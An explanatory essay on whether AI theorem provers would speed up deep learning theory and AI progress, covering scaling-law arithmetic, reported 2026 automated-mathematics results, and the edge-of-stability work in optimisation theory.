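# Would automated mathematics speed up deep learning theory and, through it, AI progress?

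## The argument and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that produced today's chatbots and image generators. Its systems are neural networks, which are large formulas containing billions of numbers that engineers adjust until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers found most of their methods for adjusting these numbers by trial and error. Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of how neural networks train, what they learn and how well they perform. It does not yet fully explain why the engineers' methods work.

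Automated mathematics means AI systems that prove theorems, find constructions or write machine-checked proofs with little human help. In 2026 such systems began to settle problems that mathematicians had left open for decades, among them the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, as Fortune (2026) reported. The obvious thought is that AI could now supply the mathematics that deep learning lacks, and that AI progress would speed up as a result. That thought rests on five premises:

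1. AI systems can do research mathematics cheaply.
2. Missing mathematics is what holds deep learning theory back.
3. Better theory yields better training methods.
4. Those methods save a lot of computing power.
5. Nothing else then becomes the limit on progress.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. Each premise can also be partly true, so the more likely outcome is a speed-up that shrinks at each step, and the interesting question is how much of it reaches AI progress.

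### Networks, loss and proofs

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list by a table of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative entry with zero. The numbers in these tables, called weights, hold everything the network has learned.

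The loss is a number for how badly the network predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Engineers average this over many tokens and try to make the average small. Their basic tool is gradient descent, which repeats one step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss they give. The gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training is slow if η is too small, and the loss can increase sharply if it is too large. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of text, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) is usually more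 elaborate than this. Much of the trial and error in deep learning goes into choices like these, along with the arrangement of the layers and the mix of training data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For standard language models, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per weight for the prediction and about four more for the gradient.

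A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The program can check whether the proof establishes the statement, but not whether the statement describes anything real. This limit is important for deep learning. For example, a Lean proof might show that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss on every function of a certain class, but researchers would still need measurements to find out whether the loss of a large language model belongs to that class.

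### What a saving in compute means

Researchers summarise how loss depends on size and data with a scaling law. DeepMind researchers used this form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, and N and D are the numbers of weights and tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set how much loss a finite model and a finite data set add, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those additions shrink as the model and the data grow. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. The law describes measurements, and one thing a theory still needs to explain is why the exponents have the values they do.

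The law lets us measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. With the invented constants E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 800, and a = b = 1/3, a model with a billion weights, trained on eight billion tokens, has a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Its training takes 4.8 × 10^19 operations. Suppose a new optimiser brings the same model, on the same data, down to 2.42. The old optimiser can match that with the least compute by shrinking both 0.4 terms to 0.36, which takes about 1.37 times as many weights and 1.37 times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of the two, so this 3% drop in loss is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.37 × 1.37, or about 1.88.

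If the new optimiser works by cutting A and B by a tenth, it saves that same factor of 1.88 at every size, which is called a scale-invariant gain. Raising the exponents a and b from 1/3 to 0.35, with everything else unchanged, saves a factor of about 8.8 for the billion-weight model and about 17.6 for a model with a thousand times as many weights and a thousand times as many tokens. This is a scale-dependent gain, and a theorem that showed how to get one would be worth far more to the companies training the largest models than a theorem that reduced a constant.

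### Where each premise could fail

The premise that automated mathematics is cheap is the easiest to check, because reports of solved problems give dates and sometimes costs. Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, cites OpenAI for long-open problems solved with a few thousand dollars of tokens. The abstract for a Princeton University talk, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, gives a cost of $20 to $30 per problem on a test modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent on problems that stayed unsolved. The argument also requires success in particular fields, mainly optimisation, probability and statistics, and success in one field may not carry over to another. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that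 AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time. According to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, by August 2026 he had conceded a major bet on the subject and expected that models would before long manage the kinds of research they still could not do.

The premise about missing mathematics looks shakier. Proofs help a field that has good conjectures it cannot prove, but they help much less if the field has not worked out which quantities to define or which questions to ask. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that mathematicians prize open problems partly because a solution is easy to verify as new and interesting, and that solving them may not be the most important contribution. It also values posing problems and building theories, and warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of these should expect disappointment. Schneier on Security's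 *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts AI's advances so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In deep learning theory, a counterexample can disprove a false belief about training, and a technique borrowed from another field can close the gap in a convergence proof. Neither amounts to a new framework, though, and if that is what the field lacks, even many correct proofs might advance it little. The evidence to look for is a list of precise open questions that theorists think would matter if answered, and a record of AI answering some.

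History can partly show whether theory yields methods. For each technique that reduced the compute needed for training, we can check whether the mathematics came before it, came afterwards as an explanation, or never came. We can measure the size of the reduction as in the example above, but only the gain over what engineers would have found by trial and error in the same months counts. A theorem that recommends a learning rate everybody already uses therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.

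The argument also depends on limits outside mathematics. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking the results. In deep learning, those experiments use scarce computing power. Forethought adds that even a real speed-up might fade, because researchers pick the easiest software improvements first and each further one takes more effort. Measurements of how much research slows when experiments become scarce would be direct evidence about these limits.

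### Hilton's forecast and the replies

People disagree about the argument in the discussion under Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). Hilton is a former set theorist who studies the theory of neural networks at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The exchange took place after July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

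Hilton defined a "vastly superhuman" system as one that, given a mathematical problem, returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. He thought it a serious possibility that such a system would exist within four to eight years, while AI still did worse than people at most office jobs. His main reason was that mathematics is easy to check, and AI has become superhuman with fairly little research effort wherever checking is easy, as in board games. He thought two ingredients would be enough, given sufficient scale: a way of generating varied problems of steadily rising difficulty, and reliable translation between informal mathematics and formal statements. He expected skills such as running a small business to come later, because success at them can't be judged as quickly or with as much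 certainty.

He was much less enthusiastic about the benefits. He expected the largest effects in cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software does what its designers intended), and noticeably smaller ones in experimental physics and computational chemistry. In most experimental sciences, he wrote, "formal results are not the main bottleneck".

That sentence would defeat the argument about deep learning if deep learning were one of those sciences, and in daily practice it looks like one. But Hilton deliberately left any effect of AI on AI research out of his forecast, so he was not ruling on this case. One commenter took the opposite view, that deep learning is experimental because nobody has the theory, and that a superhuman mathematician could help human experts build one and move from brute-force experimentation to "principled design". The same commenter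 hoped for more efficient optimisers from theoretical computer science, and for progress on spiking networks, whose units signal through the timing of pulses as brain cells do. The commenter fairly labelled all of this speculation. The commenter essentially stated premises 2 and 3 but gave no reason to believe either.

Another commenter raised a different objection to premise 2, writing that proofs may not be the bottleneck even in the formal sciences. This person had gathered from some mathematicians that the hard part is deciding what to prove. Somebody else asked how people would use Hilton's machine if they had it today at a dollar per query. Deep learning theorists' answers to that question would be a good test of premise 2. The premise holds up well if they have hundreds of precise statements ready to submit and the results would change how people train networks, but not if they would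 spend most of the money finding out that they had chosen the wrong statements.

A commenter also argued from cost, suggesting that some industries could already describe their problems formally and still build and test prototypes only because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. With cheap proofs, they might get through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, where each had once taken six months and $50,000. The commenter did not know whether any such industry exists. Deep learning fits the description only partly. The largest training runs are so expensive that a theorem able to replace one would save many times its cost. But nobody can formally describe internet text in Lean, so any theorem about training on it has to assume a simpler kind of data, and someone still has to run the experiment to check whether the result holds for real text.

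About a year later, in *The future of human mathematics* (2026), Hilton wrote that if anything he had underestimated the pace, and that superhuman theorem proving was likely before the end of the decade. So premise 1 has grown stronger since the exchange, while the dispute over premise 2 has changed little. ARC's contest, in which entrants estimate a random neural network's average output from its weights, offers a little evidence on premise 2. Many entries in the warm-up round appeared to Hilton to be partly the work of language models, though he did not know how much. The best entries appeared to be variants of an algorithm ARC had already published, with learned networks added. This is only one contest, but it fits the familiar pattern of extending known techniques.

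### Three routes from mathematics to AI progress

In the five-premise argument, AI progress speeds up because of a theorem about neural networks, though people who expect mathematical AI to speed up AI progress often have something else in mind. Engineers could read the theorem and apply it to train better networks even if the AI system that proved it vanished the next day.

A different idea is that mathematical skill transfers to other tasks. *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, by Lovre, holds a strong version of it. Lovre expects AI to surpass human mathematicians first, because pure mathematics offers almost unlimited room for self-play, in which a system sets itself problems and learns from its own attempts. He also expects mathematical ability to generalise far, so he predicts that superhuman machine learning scientists will follow shortly afterwards, then years' worth of progress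 on architectures and training procedures in a short time, and then "superhuman everything". He grants that machine learning has a sizeable empirical side, but thinks these systems would need only a few experiments and would learn more from each than people do. This route doesn't require a theory of deep learning, although such systems might well write one along the way. It does depend on how far mathematical skill transfers. Hilton thought that today's reasoning models might already show some transfer, but he expected it to weaken as systems came to depend on specialist intuitions, and he pointed out that specialised mathematical ability transfers little even in humans. A commenter under his post argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic, matches proofs with programs. That may hold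 for programs with an exact specification, but training a better language model is a task without one.

Mathematics can also serve as training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so someone or something has to mark the answers. In a talk in Heidelberg, Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, said he expects proof-checking software to take over the marking from humans (Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which is about software engineering (SWE), explains that companies can train models more easily on tasks that are easy to check, and that a model can keep working on such a task because it can tell whether its last attempt failed. A commenter under Hilton's post wrote that cheap superhuman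 skill at everything easy to check would cover a lot of coding and some small-scale research, and that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress about three times faster. The commenter offered that figure as an example, without a calculation, and added that full automation would need skill at some tasks outside formal domains.

On this route, a company could delete every proof after training and keep the benefit, which is the reverse of what the five premises require. Much impressive evidence therefore has no bearing on premises 2 and 3. If a model trained on a million Lean problems then writes faster code for graphics chips, that is evidence for transfer, or for mathematics as training material, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can use a theorem about gradient descent.

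## What automated mathematics can and cannot do at the end of 2026

The premise that AI can do research mathematics cheaply covers at least five kinds of work. The first two are proving a claim that somebody has already stated and translating a finished proof into Lean. The third is searching for a construction, which is an object with required properties, such as an arrangement of points or a faster algorithm. The fourth is posing a conjecture, a precise statement that a mathematician believes but can't yet prove. The fifth is building a theory, which means choosing the definitions that other people will use to ask their questions.

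By the end of November 2026, AI systems had done the first three well enough to startle specialists. The evidence about conjectures is thin and mostly second-hand, and the evidence about theories consists of one promising case. This difference matters for deep learning because the dispute over premise 2 is largely about whether anyone knows what to prove.

### The October release

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August it could attach a Lean proof to each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. No one had made progress on the main question in any of these problems for at least a decade, and OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem.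 Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed.

For its much larger release of 6 October, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which draws on the company's repository. A family can hold a main result together with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

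Dividing the 372 published families by the 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but that isn't quite a success rate, because one family may settle several problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. The three-hour figure also leaves out the time spent on failures. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, which is a guess, the total is 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. The true time per family may therefore be ten times the three-hour figure, which would still be far less than the years mathematicians had spent on some of these problems.

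The famous problems in the batch include the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her (reprinted in thezvi, 2026). Another manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that narrows further up the plane, and OpenAI claims to exclude them everywhere the real part exceeds 7/8.

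Outsiders can't easily judge how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal lists the zeta result and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture as exceptions to the standard procedure, and adds that humans edited the zeta paper for readability. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

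OpenAI did not name the model, publish its full prompts or give the computing time for individual problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies for all three. OpenAI did release summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company withheld the problems the model failed to solve, which it says number in the thousands, and that Sutherland wants it to publish those too.

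That list would also help us judge how close the model is to Hilton's vastly superhuman system, which could prove in a couple of hours what would take a human ten years. The October model comes close on speed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many problems it failed on that a human could have settled in a decade.

### How far anyone has checked the proofs

About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Assuming one main result per family, that is roughly 156 of the 372. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

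On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a claim, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

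The newsletter thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. Infobae's count of only three withdrawals as of the end of November supports this. But finding an error requires reading a paper closely, and these papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. It seems about right to expect, as Sutherland does, that most of the results are correct or fixable and that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

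The results without Lean proofs are also unlikely to be a random sample. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. If translation usually takes hours, a result that still lacks a Lean version weeks later may lack it for a reason, such as missing definitions in Lean's library or a gap in the written proof that the translation exposed. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts near his own specialty, and Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check. This suggests that the share of results with Lean proofs is much lower than 42% in his field, though thirty papers are a small sample.

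### Why a precise statement and a cheap check matter

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance that at least one is correct. Someone then has to find the correct one among up to 300 plausible-looking documents. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. When each attempt is correct with probability p, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

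p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 1% and the checker accepts 5% of wrong proofs (f = 5%), only 17% of accepted proofs are right. Cutting f to 0.1% raises this to 91%, and at zero every accepted proof is right. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail 300 times in the same way. But the formula still shows why Lean is so useful. Lean brings f close to zero for the steps of a proof, and it takes little enough compute to run on every attempt.

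Lean cannot check whether the theorem stated at the top of the file is the one that matters. A person must still judge that, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, explains. Mistakes in the statement can be silly and hard to see. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a meaning in Lean that it didn't have on paper. Fortunately, a person has to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

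This is why famous open problems suit AI so well. People have already argued for years about how to state them, and the lists are public, so a company can start work right away. One website catalogues 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 remain unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

Searches for constructions benefit too, because a proposed object can be checked for the required properties. In May OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Disproving it requires arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. On 24 November the company published nine more papers, reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). They include a claim about matrix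 multiplication and a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with n entries, the number of steps grows as n log n with the standard method and as about n√(log n) with the new one. OpenAI also claims a proof that no method of a certain broad type can do better. At a million entries the formulas differ by a factor of about 4.5, which the constants they omit could easily cancel. Lean can confirm the formula, but only a test on real hardware can show whether the algorithm is faster in practice.

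Automated mathematics does much worse on questions without a precise statement, such as which quantities a theory of neural network training should track. No program can reject a bad answer to that question, so 300 attempts would produce 300 proposals for experts to read, who would probably disagree about them.

### The November claims

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page statement and the Lean files but no readable proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean code has 17 million lines. A day later two independent groups announced "full confidence" in it, Hindustan Times' *The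 Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports.

That is strong support for such a recent claim, though wider scrutiny was still pending in late November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the generalised hypothesis. If the files are right, those theorems would immediately hold without that assumption, even if nobody yet understood the argument. An engineer could likewise use a theorem about neural networks without understanding its proof, provided that the theorem's assumptions fit the network.

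Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate with few additions and multiplications. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two formulas look almost alike at every size, yet determinants of large tables are quick to compute, while nobody has found a quick general method for permanents. A proof of the conjecture would show that permanents of large tables can't be computed with few additions and multiplications.

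Anthropic posted its proof about six hours before OpenAI. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written checking programs, which guards against a bug in any one of them but not against an error in the statement being proved. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked the work, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. OpenAI's proof, also in Lean, takes a partly different approach. Independent experts still need to go through both proofs, but it is reassuring that two companies proved the same statement in partly different ways, because a subtle error in one proof would be unlikely to appear in the other.

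### Litt's objection

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who conceded a bet about AI's progress, has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is having ideas rather than proving lemmas (the smaller statements that make up a long proof). If he is right, a machine could prove many lemmas without bringing a hard problem much closer to being solved.

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof gives Litt some support, since in it a human chose the approach. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found the substitute himself, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude then suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of a quantity X in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*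 (2026). But "proving lemmas" would be an odd description of Claude's contribution, because Alpöge also credits it with the crucial steps, writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

The other results are harder to reconcile with Litt's view. Problems like VP ≠ VNP, which was open for 47 years, needed an idea, not just more expert time for routine steps. If the proofs hold, an AI system supplied much of that idea. The late-2026 results therefore largely answer Litt's argument about problems that somebody else has already stated, but not his argument about choosing which problems to state, which is the part that premise 2 depends on.

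There is a little evidence that models can pose problems too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had come up with some of the questions in OpenAI's October release itself. Those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a question that can be answered in three hours is easier than posing one that guides a field's research for decades. Joshua Gans, quoted by thezvi, thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he doesn't expect that to last long.

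The best candidate for theory building is a framework shared by several of the November results, based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Root.cz takes it as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. That may be right, and a tool that settles several old questions is worth more than one proof. Aaronson wrote after these results that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science, might not be far off. But geometers studied tensors long before 2026, and applying their methods to new problems is a different achievement from inventing the right definitions. Good definitions also tend to make proofs shorter and easier to follow, so a draft of 250,000 pages is evidence against a new theory, at least until Alpöge manages to write his argument properly. The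 usual test of a new theory is whether other people use its definitions to ask questions of their own, and by the end of November the tensor results had been public for only about a week, which is too short to tell.

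## What a theory of deep learning consists of

People mean two different things by a theory of deep learning, and automated mathematics suits one of them much better than the other. Theorists used to look mainly for guarantees, which are theorems that a training method will reach a low loss, or that a network will do well on new data, for every problem in some class. A guarantee usually has to hold even for the most awkward data set in the class. Many theorists now look for predictions of what typically happens, precise enough to compare with an experiment. Physicists do the same when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

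Premise 2, that missing mathematics is what holds the theory back, is more plausible for guarantees than for predictions, because a guarantee needs a proof and a prediction can be accurate and useful without one. Proving a precise statement, as a guarantee requires, is the kind of work AI systems did very well in 2026.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argue that the theory should aim for predictions rather than guarantees. They call it learning mechanics. In their account, guarantees worked well for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl. The loss of a neural network has a far more complicated shape, and networks train and generalise better than the old guarantees can explain. They would therefore accept approximations that experiments have tested well. They still want a mathematical theory that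 starts from the equations of training and produces numbers anyone can check. They also want it to be useful, for instance by greatly reducing the need to tune settings.

Deep learning is unusually well suited to this approach because researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights and can record every weight, gradient and loss. The approach is still difficult because billions of weights interact with each other and with complicated data.

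### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that such a theory is emerging. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, so it multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. With two layers of one weight each, a and b, the output for an input x is abx. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both start close to zero, learning is slow at first and then speeds up. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the learning equations for larger tables, with simple inputs and specially chosen starting weights. They found that the network learns the parts of a task one at a time, starting with the strongest link between input and output. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

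Networks can also become easier to analyse when they are infinitely wide, meaning each layer has infinitely many units (the entries in the list of numbers it produces). Theorists who studied this limit found that a network can train in two different ways, depending on a constant that multiplies its output. The effect appears in finite networks too. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three. With the constant at 0.1, the weights grow and line up with those of the three target units. With the constant at 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. A network whose weights hardly move can't develop new internal features, which most tasks need.

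Some measured quantities follow simple laws even though nobody can derive them, and scaling laws are the best-known example.

Theorists have also worked out how some hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, affect one another. If engineers double both the learning rate and the number of examples in each batch, and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Similar rules for model size let engineers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

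The last reason is that different networks often end up alike. Diffusion models turn random noise into images, and two with very different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same noise. If the details of the architecture matter so little, a theory may be able to ignore them.

All this makes it fairly likely that some theory of this sort will exist, but it is weaker evidence that the theory will save computing power. The exact solutions mostly cover networks that nobody would use, and the scaling laws came from measurement. The paper says that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", although it counts scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters and a few optimisers as early successes.

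### The edge of stability

One of their examples is simple enough to work through, and it involves both a guarantee and a prediction. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight x and has the shape of a bowl, L(x) = ½kx². The number k is the curvature, which is large for a narrow bowl and small for a wide one. The slope at x is kx, so one step of gradient descent with step size s (the learning rate) gives

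x ← x − skx = (1 − sk)x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − sk. After t steps, x is (1 − sk)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if 1 − sk lies between −1 and 1. Since s and k are both positive, this means that sk must be less than 2, or

k < 2/s

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 50 steps x is more than 9,000 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

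A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The sharpness is the greatest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). For a bowl in many dimensions, the calculation above works separately in each of the bowl's main directions, so the sharpness has to be below 2/s. The descent lemma, a classical guarantee, extends this to losses of other shapes. If the sharpness never exceeds some bound and the step size is less than 2 divided by that bound, every step reduces the loss until the gradient is zero. Everything so far has been derived or proved mathematically.

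Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness during training and found that networks can train successfully even when it doesn't stay below 2/s. They used all the training data at every step instead of a random batch. In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 pictures with a step size of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When the sharpness had climbed to 200, the weights began to swing from side to side along the most curved direction, further each time, as they would in a bowl that is too narrow. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. It still fell over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold.

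Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They saw it in networks of many designs, including a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

The guarantee covers a very slow way of training. For one standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues calculated that training with a step size small enough to stay below the threshold throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a much larger step size took 329. They also tried the textbook advice of resetting the step size at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which did clearly worse than keeping it fixed.

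Before this measurement, Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that training raises the sharpness until it reaches a limit of stability. Their limit becomes 2/s when every step uses all the data, but they experimented only with random batches, so they had not seen how closely networks stick to it.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings don't grow forever. Picture the loss as a valley, with the weights bouncing between its walls at a distance x from the floor. The bouncing adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so gradient descent also moves the weights towards wider parts of the valley, and larger swings make this effect stronger. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/s. Putting a curvature of 2/s + y into the formula for the bowl, and adding the effect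 of the swings on the sharpness, gives

x ← −(1 + sy)x

y ← y + s(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which training would raise the sharpness without swings, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. It eventually drops below 2/s, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, a smooth version of these equations is the standard predator-prey model in ecology.

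That derivation ignored small terms. Damian and colleagues then proved a theorem that keeps track of the errors. It requires that the sharpness tends to rise, that only one direction has reached the threshold, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. Then the true loss, sharpness and weights stay close to their predicted values for a limited number of steps. They had to train networks to find out whether the conditions were realistic. In some runs one condition failed, and they derived more general equations to handle this.

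In most training runs, several directions reach the threshold, and their swings affect one another, often chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts only the average path of the weights, not the individual swings. Measurements had shown that the sharpness stays near 2/s, so the paper assumes this and solves for the size of swing that would keep it there. For a single direction, the average of x² comes out as 2α/β, the balance point in the equations above. The argument is openly informal, but the predicted path stays close to the path of real, fairly small networks over long stretches of training.

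Nobody has a good explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier papers assumed the rise without giving a mechanism. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes one, and says existing results describe what happens near the threshold but not why training moves toward it from an arbitrary start. Theorists have proofs for simplified networks. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a proof from 2022 covers two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives a proof for a tiny nonlinear network, but it requires a step size of at least 0.9 and starting weights within narrow ranges.

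When networks are trained on random batches, as engineers do in practice, the sharpness need not settle at a fixed value, and theorists first have to decide what "stable" should mean. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) addresses this problem.

### How much of this could a prover have done?

Suppose that theorists had owned a superhuman theorem prover all along. It could have helped with some parts of this work and not others.

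| Step | Kind of work | Could they have handed it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl is stable only if its curvature is below 2/s | Derivation and proof | Yes |
| Training raises the sharpness up to a stability limit | Conjecture | No, it grew out of experiments |
| The sharpness reaches 2/s in real networks and stays there | Measurement | No |
| Large swings lower the sharpness | Derivation | Yes, once someone asked what stops the rise |
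| The predictions hold up to small errors | Proof | Yes, once someone chose the conditions |
| A smooth average path matches real training | Derivation, then measurement | Only the derivation |
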